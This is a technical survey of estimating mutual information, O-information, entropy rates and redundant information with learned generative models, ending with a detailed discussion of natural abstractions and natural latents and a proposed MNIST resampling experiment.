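Neither method was best in every test, and Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is. They explain MINDE's difficulty with the 512 features by saying that generative methods must learn everything about each image, including details the two images don't share. The neural estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, and compressing the images first helped them too.

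The effect of unshared detail is clearest in the 64-dimensional synthetic data. MINDE recovered about 100 nats of mutual information when the individual variables were Gaussian and only 50 when they were uniform, although the dependence between x and y was identical and the true value was 128 nats in both cases.

Diffusion models also never train on perfectly clean data, and the noise loses information when two variables are almost copies of each other. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the mutual information is 10.0 nats. Adding independent noise to both, with variance 10⁻⁵ times the signal's, reduces it to 5.4 nats.

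Newer methods change the process that connects the distributions. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) works directly with discrete values. Its test images are 32 × 32 black-and-white pictures of rectangles, and noise in their coordinates sets the true mutual information. After training on 100,000 samples, the method was accurate in cases where its competitors failed. This result is encouraging for discrete images, but four numbers determine each rectangle, and a photograph contains far more unshared detail.

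### Redundancy minus synergy

Mutual information doesn't show how several variables divide up what they carry about a target. Partial information decomposition splits the information that X₁ and X₂ carry about a target T into a redundant part R that either provides, unique parts U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part S that only the pair provides. The parts must satisfy

- I(T;X₁) = R + U₁
- I(T;X₂) = R + U₂
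- I(T;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These are three equations for four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information can't determine R. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and T records both. One solution has 1 bit of unique information from each coin and nothing else. Another has 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Choosing between them requires a further principle about what it means to share information, which a better density model would not provide. *SΩI* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2024) lists proposals based on game theory, set theory, data privacy and other ideas, and reports no consensus.

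The difference R − S needs no extra principle, since the equations give R − S = I(T;X₁) + I(T;X₂) − I(T;X₁,X₂). For larger systems, *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced the O-information, which is total correlation minus *dual total correlation*:

Ω = TC − DTC, where DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Three copies of one fair coin have a TC of 2 bits and a DTC of 1, so Ω is +1. In the earlier example, where the third coin shows whether the first two match, TC is 1 and DTC is 2, so Ω is −1. Combining the two systems gives Ω = 0, although the six coins contain both redundancy and synergy. The O-information therefore can't test a theory that is only about the amount of redundancy.

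SΩI estimates total correlation and dual total correlation with a denoising network. For total correlation, it compares the best guess of all the clean values, given all the noisy ones, with separate guesses of each clean value given only its own noisy value. If the variables are independent, the guesses agree. For dual total correlation, each separate guess also uses the clean values of the other variables. As in MINDE, the network works on real data with added noise.

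On synthetic systems of ten variables, SΩI's estimates were close to the known values, while methods that combined separate estimates of mutual information did badly when synergy dominated. Bounoua and colleagues then applied SΩI to recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The O-information was higher after a new image appeared than after a repeated one, both when the analysis covered three brain areas and when it covered six. This agrees with an earlier analysis by another group, but nobody knows the true value for the recordings.

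*FMMI* (2025) instead uses flow matching to estimate the O-information from differences of entropies. Since Ω contains the joint entropy twice, the joint model's divergence would enter the estimate twice if the models were trained separately. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) reports that synergy dominates in typical large systems, not only in rare configurations, so a negative Ω may not be unusual for a large system.

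### Redundancy in natural images

The efficient-coding hypothesis proposes that the early visual system evolved to represent natural images with little redundancy. If so, the total correlation among neurons' responses should be lower than the total correlation among pixels. Measuring either quantity appears to require a density over whole images.

For invertible linear filters, y = Wx, a comparison doesn't need one. The total correlation of the filter outputs is

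TC(y) = Σ H(yᵢ) − log |det W| − H(x).

The unknown entropy H(x) is the same for every set of filters, so it cancels when an experimenter compares two sets. The remaining entropies are of scalar variables, which makes them much easier to estimate.

*Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008) concludes that orientation-selective filters have no clear advantage in reducing redundancy, at least in a linear representation, and argues that a gain below 5% is small. These filters respond to edges of a particular orientation, as do many cells in the primary visual cortex, which efficient coding had seemed to explain. Errors that a learned density makes on images unlike real ones can't explain the paper's result, because the comparison depends only on the filters' responses to real images.

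Real visual responses are nonlinear, so an average that depends on the images replaces log |det W|. *Visual Information flow in Wilson-Cowan networks* (2019) notes that this difficulty has led some researchers to use only linear filters or to measure mutual information between pairs of responses. Pairwise measurements can miss redundancy entirely, as in the example of the three coins. The paper instead uses Gaussianization, which transforms the data layer by layer until they look Gaussian and adds up the redundancy that each layer removes.

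*Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) applied the method to natural images and to the responses that a model of human vision gave to them. The vision model removed more redundancy at the combinations of brightness and contrast that are most common in natural images, as the hypothesis predicts. The method evaluates its learned transformation at real images and the responses to them, so errors away from the data again matter little. The biological evidence is weaker, because the responses came from a model rather than from recorded neurons.

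A learned density can also give a lower bound on the total correlation of the pixels. Suppose each colour value has an entropy of 7.5 bits on its own, and a model encodes whole images at 2.35 bits per dimension. The total correlation is then at least 5.15 bits per dimension, or about 15,800 bits per image. An older model at 3.35 bits per dimension would give a bound about 3,100 bits lower for the same images.

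This bound is consistent with McAllester and Stratos, whose limit applies to a single mutual information. Total correlation is the sum of the information that each value shares with the values before it. An image has thousands of these terms, and for 8-bit colour values each term is at most 8 bits, far below the limit.

### Entropy and memory in language

The entropy rate of a language is the average information per word, given the preceding words. A perfect language model's log-loss on real text would equal the entropy of the text it generates. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the two differed for several models. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but the entropy of its generated text corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, or about 1.4 bits more per word. The entropy of the generated text was close to the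 log-loss at first and rose as the text grew longer.

A model with only a small error on real text can still often generate bad text. For example, suppose a model is perfect except that, at every word, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. Its loss on real text is only about 0.001 nats per word higher than a perfect model's, yet 63% of the 1,000-word texts it generates will end in random words.

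In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. On stories and encyclopedia articles, a tenfold increase in size shrank the gap between entropy and log-loss by only about 11%. On code, it roughly halved the gap. They suggest that models derail after generating a token they rarely saw in training. Ordinary text has a long tail of rare words, so more data keeps adding new ones.

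Testing a theory on generated text instead of real text can reverse the result. The *entropy rate constancy principle* holds that the information per word, given all the preceding text, stays about the same throughout a text. Cao and colleagues found that log-loss on human text was flat or fell slightly, in line with the principle. On generated text, entropy rose steadily, so an experimenter who used only samples would wrongly reject the principle. Here the model's errors on text unlike the real data do affect the result, because each unlikely word it generates leads it into contexts that are rare in real text.

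Common remedies change the distribution in other ways. Discarding unlikely tokens during generation lowers the entropy but makes the model worse at predicting real text. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, and the largest tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested had too little entropy.

Braverman and colleagues also measured a language model's memory, which they define as the mutual information between its next word Ŵ and the distant past, given the last τ words:

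I_τ = H(Ŵ | last τ words) − H(Ŵ | all earlier words).

The first entropy, which conditions on only the last τ words, is hard to compute for a model that normally sees all the preceding text. Replacing it with the log-loss of a second model that sees only τ words gives an upper bound on the mutual information, after a small adjustment to the main model. For an LSTM, the bound was 0.62 nats for words beyond the last five and 0.21 nats for words beyond the last 30. Part of each figure may come from the second model's error, since a poor short-context model raises the bound.

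This experiment largely avoids the drift that affects generated text because its contexts are real text. But Ŵ comes from the model, so the result describes how much the LSTM uses distant words, and a better model might use them more. Testing a theory about how much information distant words carry in language itself requires real words in place of Ŵ as well as in the context.

### Surprisal and reading times

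The *surprisal* of a word is −log p(word | preceding words). Psycholinguists use it to predict how long people take to read each word, on the theory that less expected words take longer to process. The model evaluates sentences that people read, so the result isn't affected if the model also assigns high probabilities to garbled text. Unlike an entropy estimate, though, the test depends on the probability of each word. Errors in the probabilities of one kind of word, such as the underestimates for rare sequences that LeBrun and colleagues measured, could change the fit to reading times while hardly changing the average loss.

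Several earlier studies found that language models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports the opposite for larger models. To reconcile the findings, Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text. For most models of contemporary size, the fit to reading times was best after about two billion training tokens, then worsened with further training. Smaller models trained from scratch also fitted worse once their perplexity fell below a certain point. Oh attributes the larger models' poorer fit mainly to their huge amount of training data.

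If the theory says that readers expect words in proportion to their true frequency in text, this counts against it, because a model with lower perplexity is closer to the true distribution. But the theory may concern only the reader's own expectations. People have read much less than a large model and don't remember every earlier word. In English and Japanese, models with limited access to earlier words underpredict reading times less, which supports this second version of the theory.

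Under that interpretation, a large language model approximates the distribution of text well, but the theory concerns a reader's expectations. Nobody has samples from those expectations to check a better model against, and if researchers chose the model that best fits reading times, they could no longer use the same data as an independent test of the theory.

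## Measuring redundant information by resampling from a learned model

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a proposed explanation for why different minds end up with similar concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) splits it into two claims. The universality claim is that many cognitive systems, including people and neural networks, learn similar high-level summaries of the world. The redundancy claim is that these summaries are functions of redundant information, which is information carried by many parts of the system being observed. For example, every patch of a spinning gear carries information about its rotation speed, so observers are likely to track that speed and ignore the thermal motion of a single atom.

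The redundancy claim is about a probability distribution, so testing it on images requires a learned model to stand in for the true distribution. The proposed tests rely more heavily on this model than most of the measurements described so far, because they replace real pixels with its predictions thousands of times.

### Information that survives resampling

Wentworth, who developed the hypothesis, gives a definition in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. It applies to any set of variables with a known joint distribution:

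1. Start with a value for every variable.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given all the others.
3. Repeat this for a long time.
4. Measure the mutual information between the starting values and the current ones.

Whatever information remains is redundant. Unlike partial information decomposition, this definition needs no target variable.

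Suppose one variable is a coin flip and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, resampling either variable from the other always returns its original value, so the bit is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, almost no information about the original flip remains after 100 rounds. With two variables, information lasts indefinitely only if each variable determines it exactly.

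Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. They want the samples to quickly stop depending on the chain's starting point, and redundant information is one reason they may not. If every combination of values has positive probability, a chain with finitely many variables eventually loses all information about its starting point. Wentworth therefore works with infinitely many variables, and admits to ignoring most of the difficulties about whether to take the number of variables or the number of steps to infinity first.

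Another of Wentworth's examples shows that the order matters. Suppose 10,000 measurements of a stick each have a typical error of 1 cm. Each round redraws the stick's length given the measurements, then redraws the measurements given the length, which shifts their average by about 0.014 cm. The average wanders about 0.14 cm in 100 rounds and 14 cm in a million. The length is therefore redundant after 100 rounds, but much less so after a million.

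Wentworth also argues that distant parts of a large system become independent once you know everything that resampling conserves. The proofs are informal, and Wentworth expected them to contain subtle errors. If the argument is right, the information that resampling conserves should match the smallest summary that makes distant parts independent.

### The proposed experiment on digits

Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed computing both of these quantities for MNIST digits and comparing them:

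1. Train a generative model p, such as a normalizing flow, until it produces realistic digits, then freeze it.
2. Look for a minimal latent, the smallest summary Λ(X) of an image X that makes its pixels independent of one another. Start with the whole image as the summary. Then train Λ to reduce I(X; Λ(X)) while keeping I(Xᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Λ(X)) near zero for every pixel i, where X₋ᵢ means all the other pixels.
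3. Train conditional distributions that predict each pixel from the other 783. Draw an image from p and use these predictions to resample it pixel by pixel, many times.
4. Compare what remains of the image with Λ(X).

The optimistic prediction is that Λ(X) contains which digit the image shows and the handwriting style. Resampling would turn the image into an idealised digit with the same value and style, or make it alternate between several versions. The experimenter could check this further by repeating the search for Λ on images of a single digit, where Λ(X) should contain only style.

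Chan and colleagues proposed this but reported no results. They offered it as inspiration rather than a plan ready to carry out, and warned that optimising 784 mutual-information terms might be intractable. They also warned that the model would give high probability to some images that don't look like digits, so its redundant information might not be the kind they were looking for.

Even if the density is perfect, the search for Λ would start from an infinite value unless the experimenter used discrete pixels or added noise to the summary. This is because a flow treats pixel values as continuous, and the mutual information between a continuous image and an exact copy of it is infinite. Small errors can also add up. An error of 0.01 bits in the estimate for each of the 784 pixels could total 7.8 bits, more than twice the 3.3 bits in the digit's identity.

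### Conditionals that contradict each other

Separately trained predictions may not be consistent with any joint distribution. *CONTESTS* (2024), which tests language models for this kind of inconsistency, gives an example with two words that can each be "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and gives the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" when the second is "yes". The probability that both are "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the model also gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and gives the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" when the first is "yes", the probability that both are "yes" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

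Masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, are prone to this inconsistency. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that these models supply far more conditional probabilities than a joint distribution has free parameters. For black-and-white images of digits with 784 pixels, the joint distribution has 2⁷⁸⁴ − 1 free parameters, while the single-pixel conditionals have 784 × 2⁷⁸³, about 392 times as many. An autoregressive model that predicts pixels in one fixed order supplies exactly as many as the joint distribution needs, so its conditionals can't be inconsistent.

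A set of separately learned conditionals is called a *dependency network*. According to *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2013), such a network is likely to be inconsistent, and the distribution it produces then depends on the order in which the variables are resampled. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) points out that resampling variables at random gives a single long-run distribution under standard conditions, while resampling them in a fixed sequence generally doesn't. An experimenter should therefore pick pixels at random, as Wentworth's definition does, instead of going row by row.

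Even a unique long-run distribution may differ from the true joint distribution. *GSNs* (2015), a paper on generative stochastic networks, proves that the long-run distribution converges to the true joint distribution if the learned conditionals converge to the true ones. For finite data, the 2013 paper on dependency networks cites Hofmann's argument that small errors in the conditionals cause only small errors in the joint distribution. The argument covers discrete variables whose conditional probabilities are never zero.

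That reassurance is weakest for highly redundant variables. If two variables are exact copies of a fair bit, the learned conditionals might miscopy a 0 as a 1 with probability 1% and a 1 as a 0 with probability 0.1%. Every conditional probability is then within one percentage point of the truth. But a 0 is ten times as likely to become a 1 as a 1 is to become a 0, so in the long run the bit is 1 about 91% of the time instead of 50%. These conditionals don't contradict each other, so a consistency check would not detect the errors. In the digit experiment, similar errors could slowly turn most images into whichever digit they favour.

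Calculating every conditional from one discrete density guarantees that they are compatible, but it takes a lot of computation. With 256 grey levels, redrawing each of the 784 pixels 100 times requires about 20 million evaluations of the density for a single starting image. Another option is to look for a joint distribution that nearly reproduces the learned conditionals. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text and reports that the new conditionals occasionally predict words better than the originals, so making conditionals compatible doesn't have to make them less accurate.

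### How a 1% error erases a bit

Compatible conditionals can still give the wrong amount of redundant information. Suppose the source consists of two exact copies of a fair bit, but under the model they match only 99% of the time. Each time resampling redraws one copy from the other, it makes an error with probability 1%. After t redraws, alternating between the copies, the latest value matches the original with probability

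½(1 + 0.98ᵗ).

For t = 100 this is 56.6%, so only about 0.013 of the original bit remains, whereas under the source all of it would.

By other measures this model is very good. Its KL divergence from the source is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, and the mutual information between its two copies is 0.92 bits. Measuring the model's mutual information would give an estimate 8% too low, while resampling 100 times would give one almost 99% too low. Conversely, if the real copies match 99% of the time but the model treats them as identical, resampling from the model will preserve a bit that resampling from the source would lose.

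Redundancy is much more robust when there are many copies. Suppose 101 variables each copy a hidden fair bit with a 1% chance of error. Given the other 100 copies, each copy is distributed almost exactly as their majority value with a 1% chance of being flipped. An error therefore usually lasts only until that copy is next resampled. The bit is lost only if more than half of the copies are wrong at once, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷³ at any given moment. Doubling the error rate to 2% would make no practical difference.

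The optimistic prediction for the digit experiment therefore depends on a digit's identity behaving like the bit with 101 copies. This seems plausible, since half of a digit is often enough to recognise it. But neighbouring pixels are also near copies of each other, so resampling can preserve details that have nothing to do with the digit. Chan and colleagues describe the extreme case of a system that contains every variable exactly twice. All of its information is redundant under Wentworth's definition, even if none of it is an interesting abstraction. They suggest discarding several variables at once, but nobody has a principled rule for how many.

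### Where the chain can go

If the resampling were exact, the high-probability non-digits that Chan and colleagues mention would be less of a problem than one might expect. When the first image is a sample from p and every redraw uses p's true conditionals, each later image also has distribution p, so it is no more likely to be a strange non-digit than a fresh sample from the model is. As in the low-weight mixtures, the chance of sampling a non-digit can be very small even if some non-digits have high density.

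This protection weakens when the experimenter starts from real images. Let R be the largest value of s(x)/p(x) among those images, where s is the source distribution and p is the model. The chance of ending up in a given bad region is then at most R times that region's probability under p. R is at least 2 to the power of the KL divergence in bits, so if the divergence is 100 bits, the bound is useless unless the region's probability under p is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

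Approximate conditionals add a small error at every redraw, and in the worst case these errors add up. Redrawing each MNIST pixel 100 times takes 78,400 steps. To guarantee that the final distribution is within 10 percentage points of the correct one for every possible event, each redraw would have to be accurate to about one part in a million. Real errors may partly cancel, or the other pixels may correct them, as in the majority vote. But they can also compound, because once enough redrawn pixels have replaced real ones, the network has to predict from images unlike any in its training data. Language models can similarly produce worse text when they continue from their own output.

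If the model puts substantial probability on images unlike the data, even exact resampling will eventually reach them. In the earlier mixture of 1% good images and 99% white noise, a long enough chain would spend 99% of its time on noise. The chain might take an enormous number of steps to reach the noise, so the problem might not show up in a short run.

### Natural latents and tiny mixtures

A newer version of the theory avoids long chains. It defines a *natural latent*, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe using two conditions on a summary variable Λ:

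- **Mediation:** the observed variables are independent of one another given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** each observed variable is enough on its own to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can estimate it accurately from any part of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the detailed state of one part doesn't help you predict the state of a separate part. A weaker version of redundancy requires only that you can recover Λ after leaving out any one variable. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times meets this condition, because you can estimate it about as well from 999 of the rolls.

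Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one observer's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent another observer might use. In outline, whatever X₁ and X₂ each determine is information they share, and any variable that makes them independent must contain that information. The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that both observers have the same distribution over the data. A stand-in's distribution differs from the source's, so the theorem does not guarantee that the stand-in's natural latents resemble those of the source.

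*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives an example where this fails badly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a million bits long. Distribution P makes them identical with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise draws them independently. Distribution Q swaps these two probabilities, so it almost always makes them identical. The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction.

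Under P, an empty summary is natural, with an error of only about 10⁻⁹ bits, because X₁ and X₂ are almost always independent. Under Q, the whole million-bit string X₁ is natural, with a similarly small error. The natural latents of the two distributions therefore differ by a million bits, although the divergence between the distributions is only 50 bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, 50 bits would be 0.016 bits per dimension, a small difference by the standards of published models.

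This example does not mean that every model 50 bits from its source has the wrong latents. A few samples from P and Q would be enough to see that one produces matching strings and the other doesn't. For natural latents, the statistic to check is therefore how the parts of a sample depend on one another.

### Resampling each variable once

Wentworth and Lorell partly repaired the problem with a construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. For each variable Xᵢ, they draw a new value X′ᵢ given the original values of all the others, then use the whole set X′ as the latent. If a natural latent exists, each new value should preserve it while replacing the unrelated detail. Their post proves that if any latent approximately satisfies mediation and strong redundancy, X′ does too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. The proof requires at least three variables.

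They checked this on 24 noisy measurements of a hidden number. The strong redundancy error was 2.139 bits for the hidden number and 2.131 bits for X′. For the weaker version of redundancy, both errors were only 0.030 bits. A single measurement revealed the hidden number poorly, but 23 revealed it almost as well as all 24.

For P and Q, the latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain. But the distribution of the data given a latent's value differs by only about 100 bits on average. An addition to the 2024 post gives a general bound. If P and Q are any two distributions over n variables, the average divergence between their ways of drawing X′ from the same data is at most

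n × KL(P‖Q).

The bound includes a factor of n because the construction makes n predictions, one for each variable, and the error in each can be as large as the whole KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre. For 784 pixels and a divergence of 50 bits, it is 39,200 bits, although a black-and-white image of a digit contains at most 784 bits. Dividing the image into two halves lowers the bound to 100 bits, which is still far above the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

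A single step has a practical advantage, because every prediction starts from real data and the chain ends before it can drift. In the example with two copies of a bit, one redraw under the noisy model keeps 0.92 bits of the original, while 100 redraws keep only 0.013 bits. But one redraw also keeps information that further resampling would remove, so it measures something closer to ordinary mutual information.

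### A failed theorem and its replacement

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which covered two variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about a latent Λ, and a new latent Λ′ is drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Once you know X₂, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′. The theorem was supposed to show that once you know X₁, X₂ gives almost no further information about Λ′ either, with an error at most nine times the sum of the original errors, each measured by KL divergence.

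The proof shrank all the errors together until they were tiny, replaced KL divergence with a squared geometric distance, and applied the triangle inequality. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that shrinking the errors also shrinks the probabilities, so the ratios between probabilities don't approach 1 and the approximation fails. They also found counterexamples to the theorem itself, including a family in which the new error can be arbitrarily many times larger than the original errors.

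These counterexamples put nearly all the probability on one outcome, and some gave other outcomes a probability of only about 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical searches but had attributed them to rounding error. After checking the new ones, they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. An outcome with probability 10⁻⁹⁰ would never occur in an experiment, but a theorem about all distributions must also hold for those that include such outcomes.

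Part of the argument still holds. Let P be the joint distribution of the data and Λ. Redrawing Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone, gives a new distribution at some KL divergence from P. They proved that redrawing from one and then the other gives a distribution whose divergence from P is at most the sum of those two. This bounds an average error under P, but the failed theorem needed a bound on the average under the distribution after the first redraw. An outcome that is rare under P can be much more common after that redraw, so an error that is small on average under P may be large on average after it.

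On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved a replacement using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence,

JS(U‖V) = ½ KL(U‖M) + ½ KL(V‖M),

where M is the equal mixture of U and V. This never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors from assuming that X₁ alone, or X₂ alone, contains all the data's information about Λ, and let ε_med be the mediation error. If you redraw Λ from X₁ alone, the new latent has no error of the first kind, and each of the other two is at most

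5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

Unlike the failed theorem, this one also covers mediation. It concerns different latents under one distribution, so it does not show that a stand-in has the same natural latents as its source.

The JS divergence between P and Q in the tiny-mixtures example is almost 1 bit, the maximum, which fits the intuition that they are very different. But a small JS divergence does not rule out large errors measured in bits of information. If two distributions differ only because one replaces 1% of its samples with unrelated million-bit strings, their JS divergence is at most 0.01 bits, but the strings add about 10,000 bits to the average information in a sample. Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should switch to JS divergence.

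A small JS divergence between a stand-in and its source would be hard to achieve for detailed images. JS divergence is the information that one sample gives about which of the two distributions it came from. Rafi and colleagues' classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on 64 × 64 faces from StyleGAN2, which implies a JS divergence of at least 0.98 bits. A theorem that required a small JS divergence would therefore not apply to that model.

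### Results from 2026

*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects natural latents to older work in information theory. Gács and Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest quantity that you can compute with certainty from either one alone. Two exact copies of a fair bit have 1 bit of common information. If one copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by an independent fair bit, the common information falls to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.955 bits.

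Gács–Körner common information depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how likely they are. Many image models give every combination of pixel values a positive probability, so the exact common information under these models is zero regardless of the data. An experimenter therefore has to look for approximate natural latents.

Wyner asked instead how much information a variable must contain to explain all the dependence between two others. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the answer is 0.873 bits, which is more than their mutual information of 0.531 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner's quantity are equal.

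*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close an approximate latent can get. For any distribution and any latent,

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side adds up the information about Λ that each variable contains and the other doesn't. If Λ explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, the last term is zero, and any information in Λ beyond their mutual information becomes redundancy error.

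If X₁ and X₂ are jointly Gaussian with a positive correlation ρ, a latent that explains all their dependence must have a redundancy error averaging at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per variable. This bound rises towards half a bit as the variables become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly identical. Similarly, if two people each see a long, separate series of rolls of the same die, adding the second series to the first doubles the data and provides about half a bit more information about the die's bias, however long the series are.

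So in the digit experiment, a redundancy error of half a bit would not necessarily count against the theory or the density. Allowing a little unexplained dependence reduces the error, and the post gives the exact trade-off for Gaussians. According to the post, Gaussian methods don't extend to distributions that almost separate into distinct groups, such as the tiny mixtures. Images of ten different digits may be closer to these distributions than to a Gaussian.

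The failed resampling theorem had also undermined *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which aimed to show that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, there is also one that is a function of the data. This result matters for the digit experiment because Λ(X) is a function of the data. In August 2026 Lorell published a new computer-checked proof in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. It shows that, for two variables with finitely many values, the total error of the best function is at most 1,771 times that of any latent, including random ones.

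Other contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and then 96, and one proved that it can't be less than 1.948. With a constant of 96, a random latent with a total error of 0.1 bits guarantees only that there is a function with an error of at most 9.6 bits, which is again more than the information in a digit's identity. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2, which would lower that limit to about 0.2 bits. A separate proof covers any number of variables, but its constant depends on how many there are.

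### Attempts with image generators

In 2022 Wentworth reported results from two experiments other than the digit experiment. Calculating "local" natural abstractions in a generative image network had worked quite well, but an attempt with Jeffery Andrade on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, had basically failed. Neither experiment had a full write-up at the time.

*The Plan − 2024 Update* describes a more ambitious attempt, in which Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them, hoping the changes would match human concepts. They deliberately took the easiest and roughest approach at each stage. It did not work very well, and they got so little useful feedback that they later called the project "a pretty major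 mistake".

In a discussion below the update, Wentworth explained that the earlier success was on a small MNIST network and that the later results were about equally good. The earlier experiment counted as a success if it moved anything in the image in a natural way, but the standard was different for the editor, which was supposed to do things like move one person's head. These results provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis because the project had no test that could distinguish a wrong theory from a rough implementation.

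By the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that their main focus had since moved beyond natural latents. It also lists an unsolved problem that directly affects resampling. Filling in the details of a small region given a high-level summary first requires a realistic sample of the region's boundary, and they don't know how to get one.

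### Interpreting a null result

If the model gives every combination of pixel values a positive probability, the final images in the digit experiment will eventually be unrelated to the starting ones, whether or not the hypothesis is true. This null result can count against the theory only if the theory predicts how many steps information about the starting digit should last, and Wentworth's definition for infinite systems does not give a number for 784 pixels. Recording the remaining information after every sweep would at least show whether it levels off for a while before disappearing.

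The learned density could also be at fault. An experimenter could test this on artificial digits made from ten templates with independent noise in each pixel, because their exact conditional distributions are easy to calculate. If the template survives resampling with the exact conditionals but not with the learned ones, the learned density is the problem. If it disappears at the same rate with both, the problem is the definition or the number of steps. With real digits, the experimenter could train a classifier to distinguish resampled images from untouched ones. After the step at which the classifier can do this easily, the results reflect the model more than they reflect handwriting.

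The estimator is the easiest of the three to check, at least for digit identity. A classifier that predicts the original digit from the resampled image gives a lower bound on how much of the 3.3 bits remains. Handwriting style has no short list of labels, so checking the estimator for style would raise the same difficulties as estimating mutual information between whole images.

A positive result would also need a control. Resampling one pixel at a time may preserve a digit only because neighbouring pixels keep each stroke in place. The experimenter could cut real digits into pieces, rearrange the pieces into meaningless scribbles, and train a second model on those. If the scribbles last for as many resampling steps as the digits, the original result is evidence of local redundancy between pixels, not of an abstraction such as "seven".
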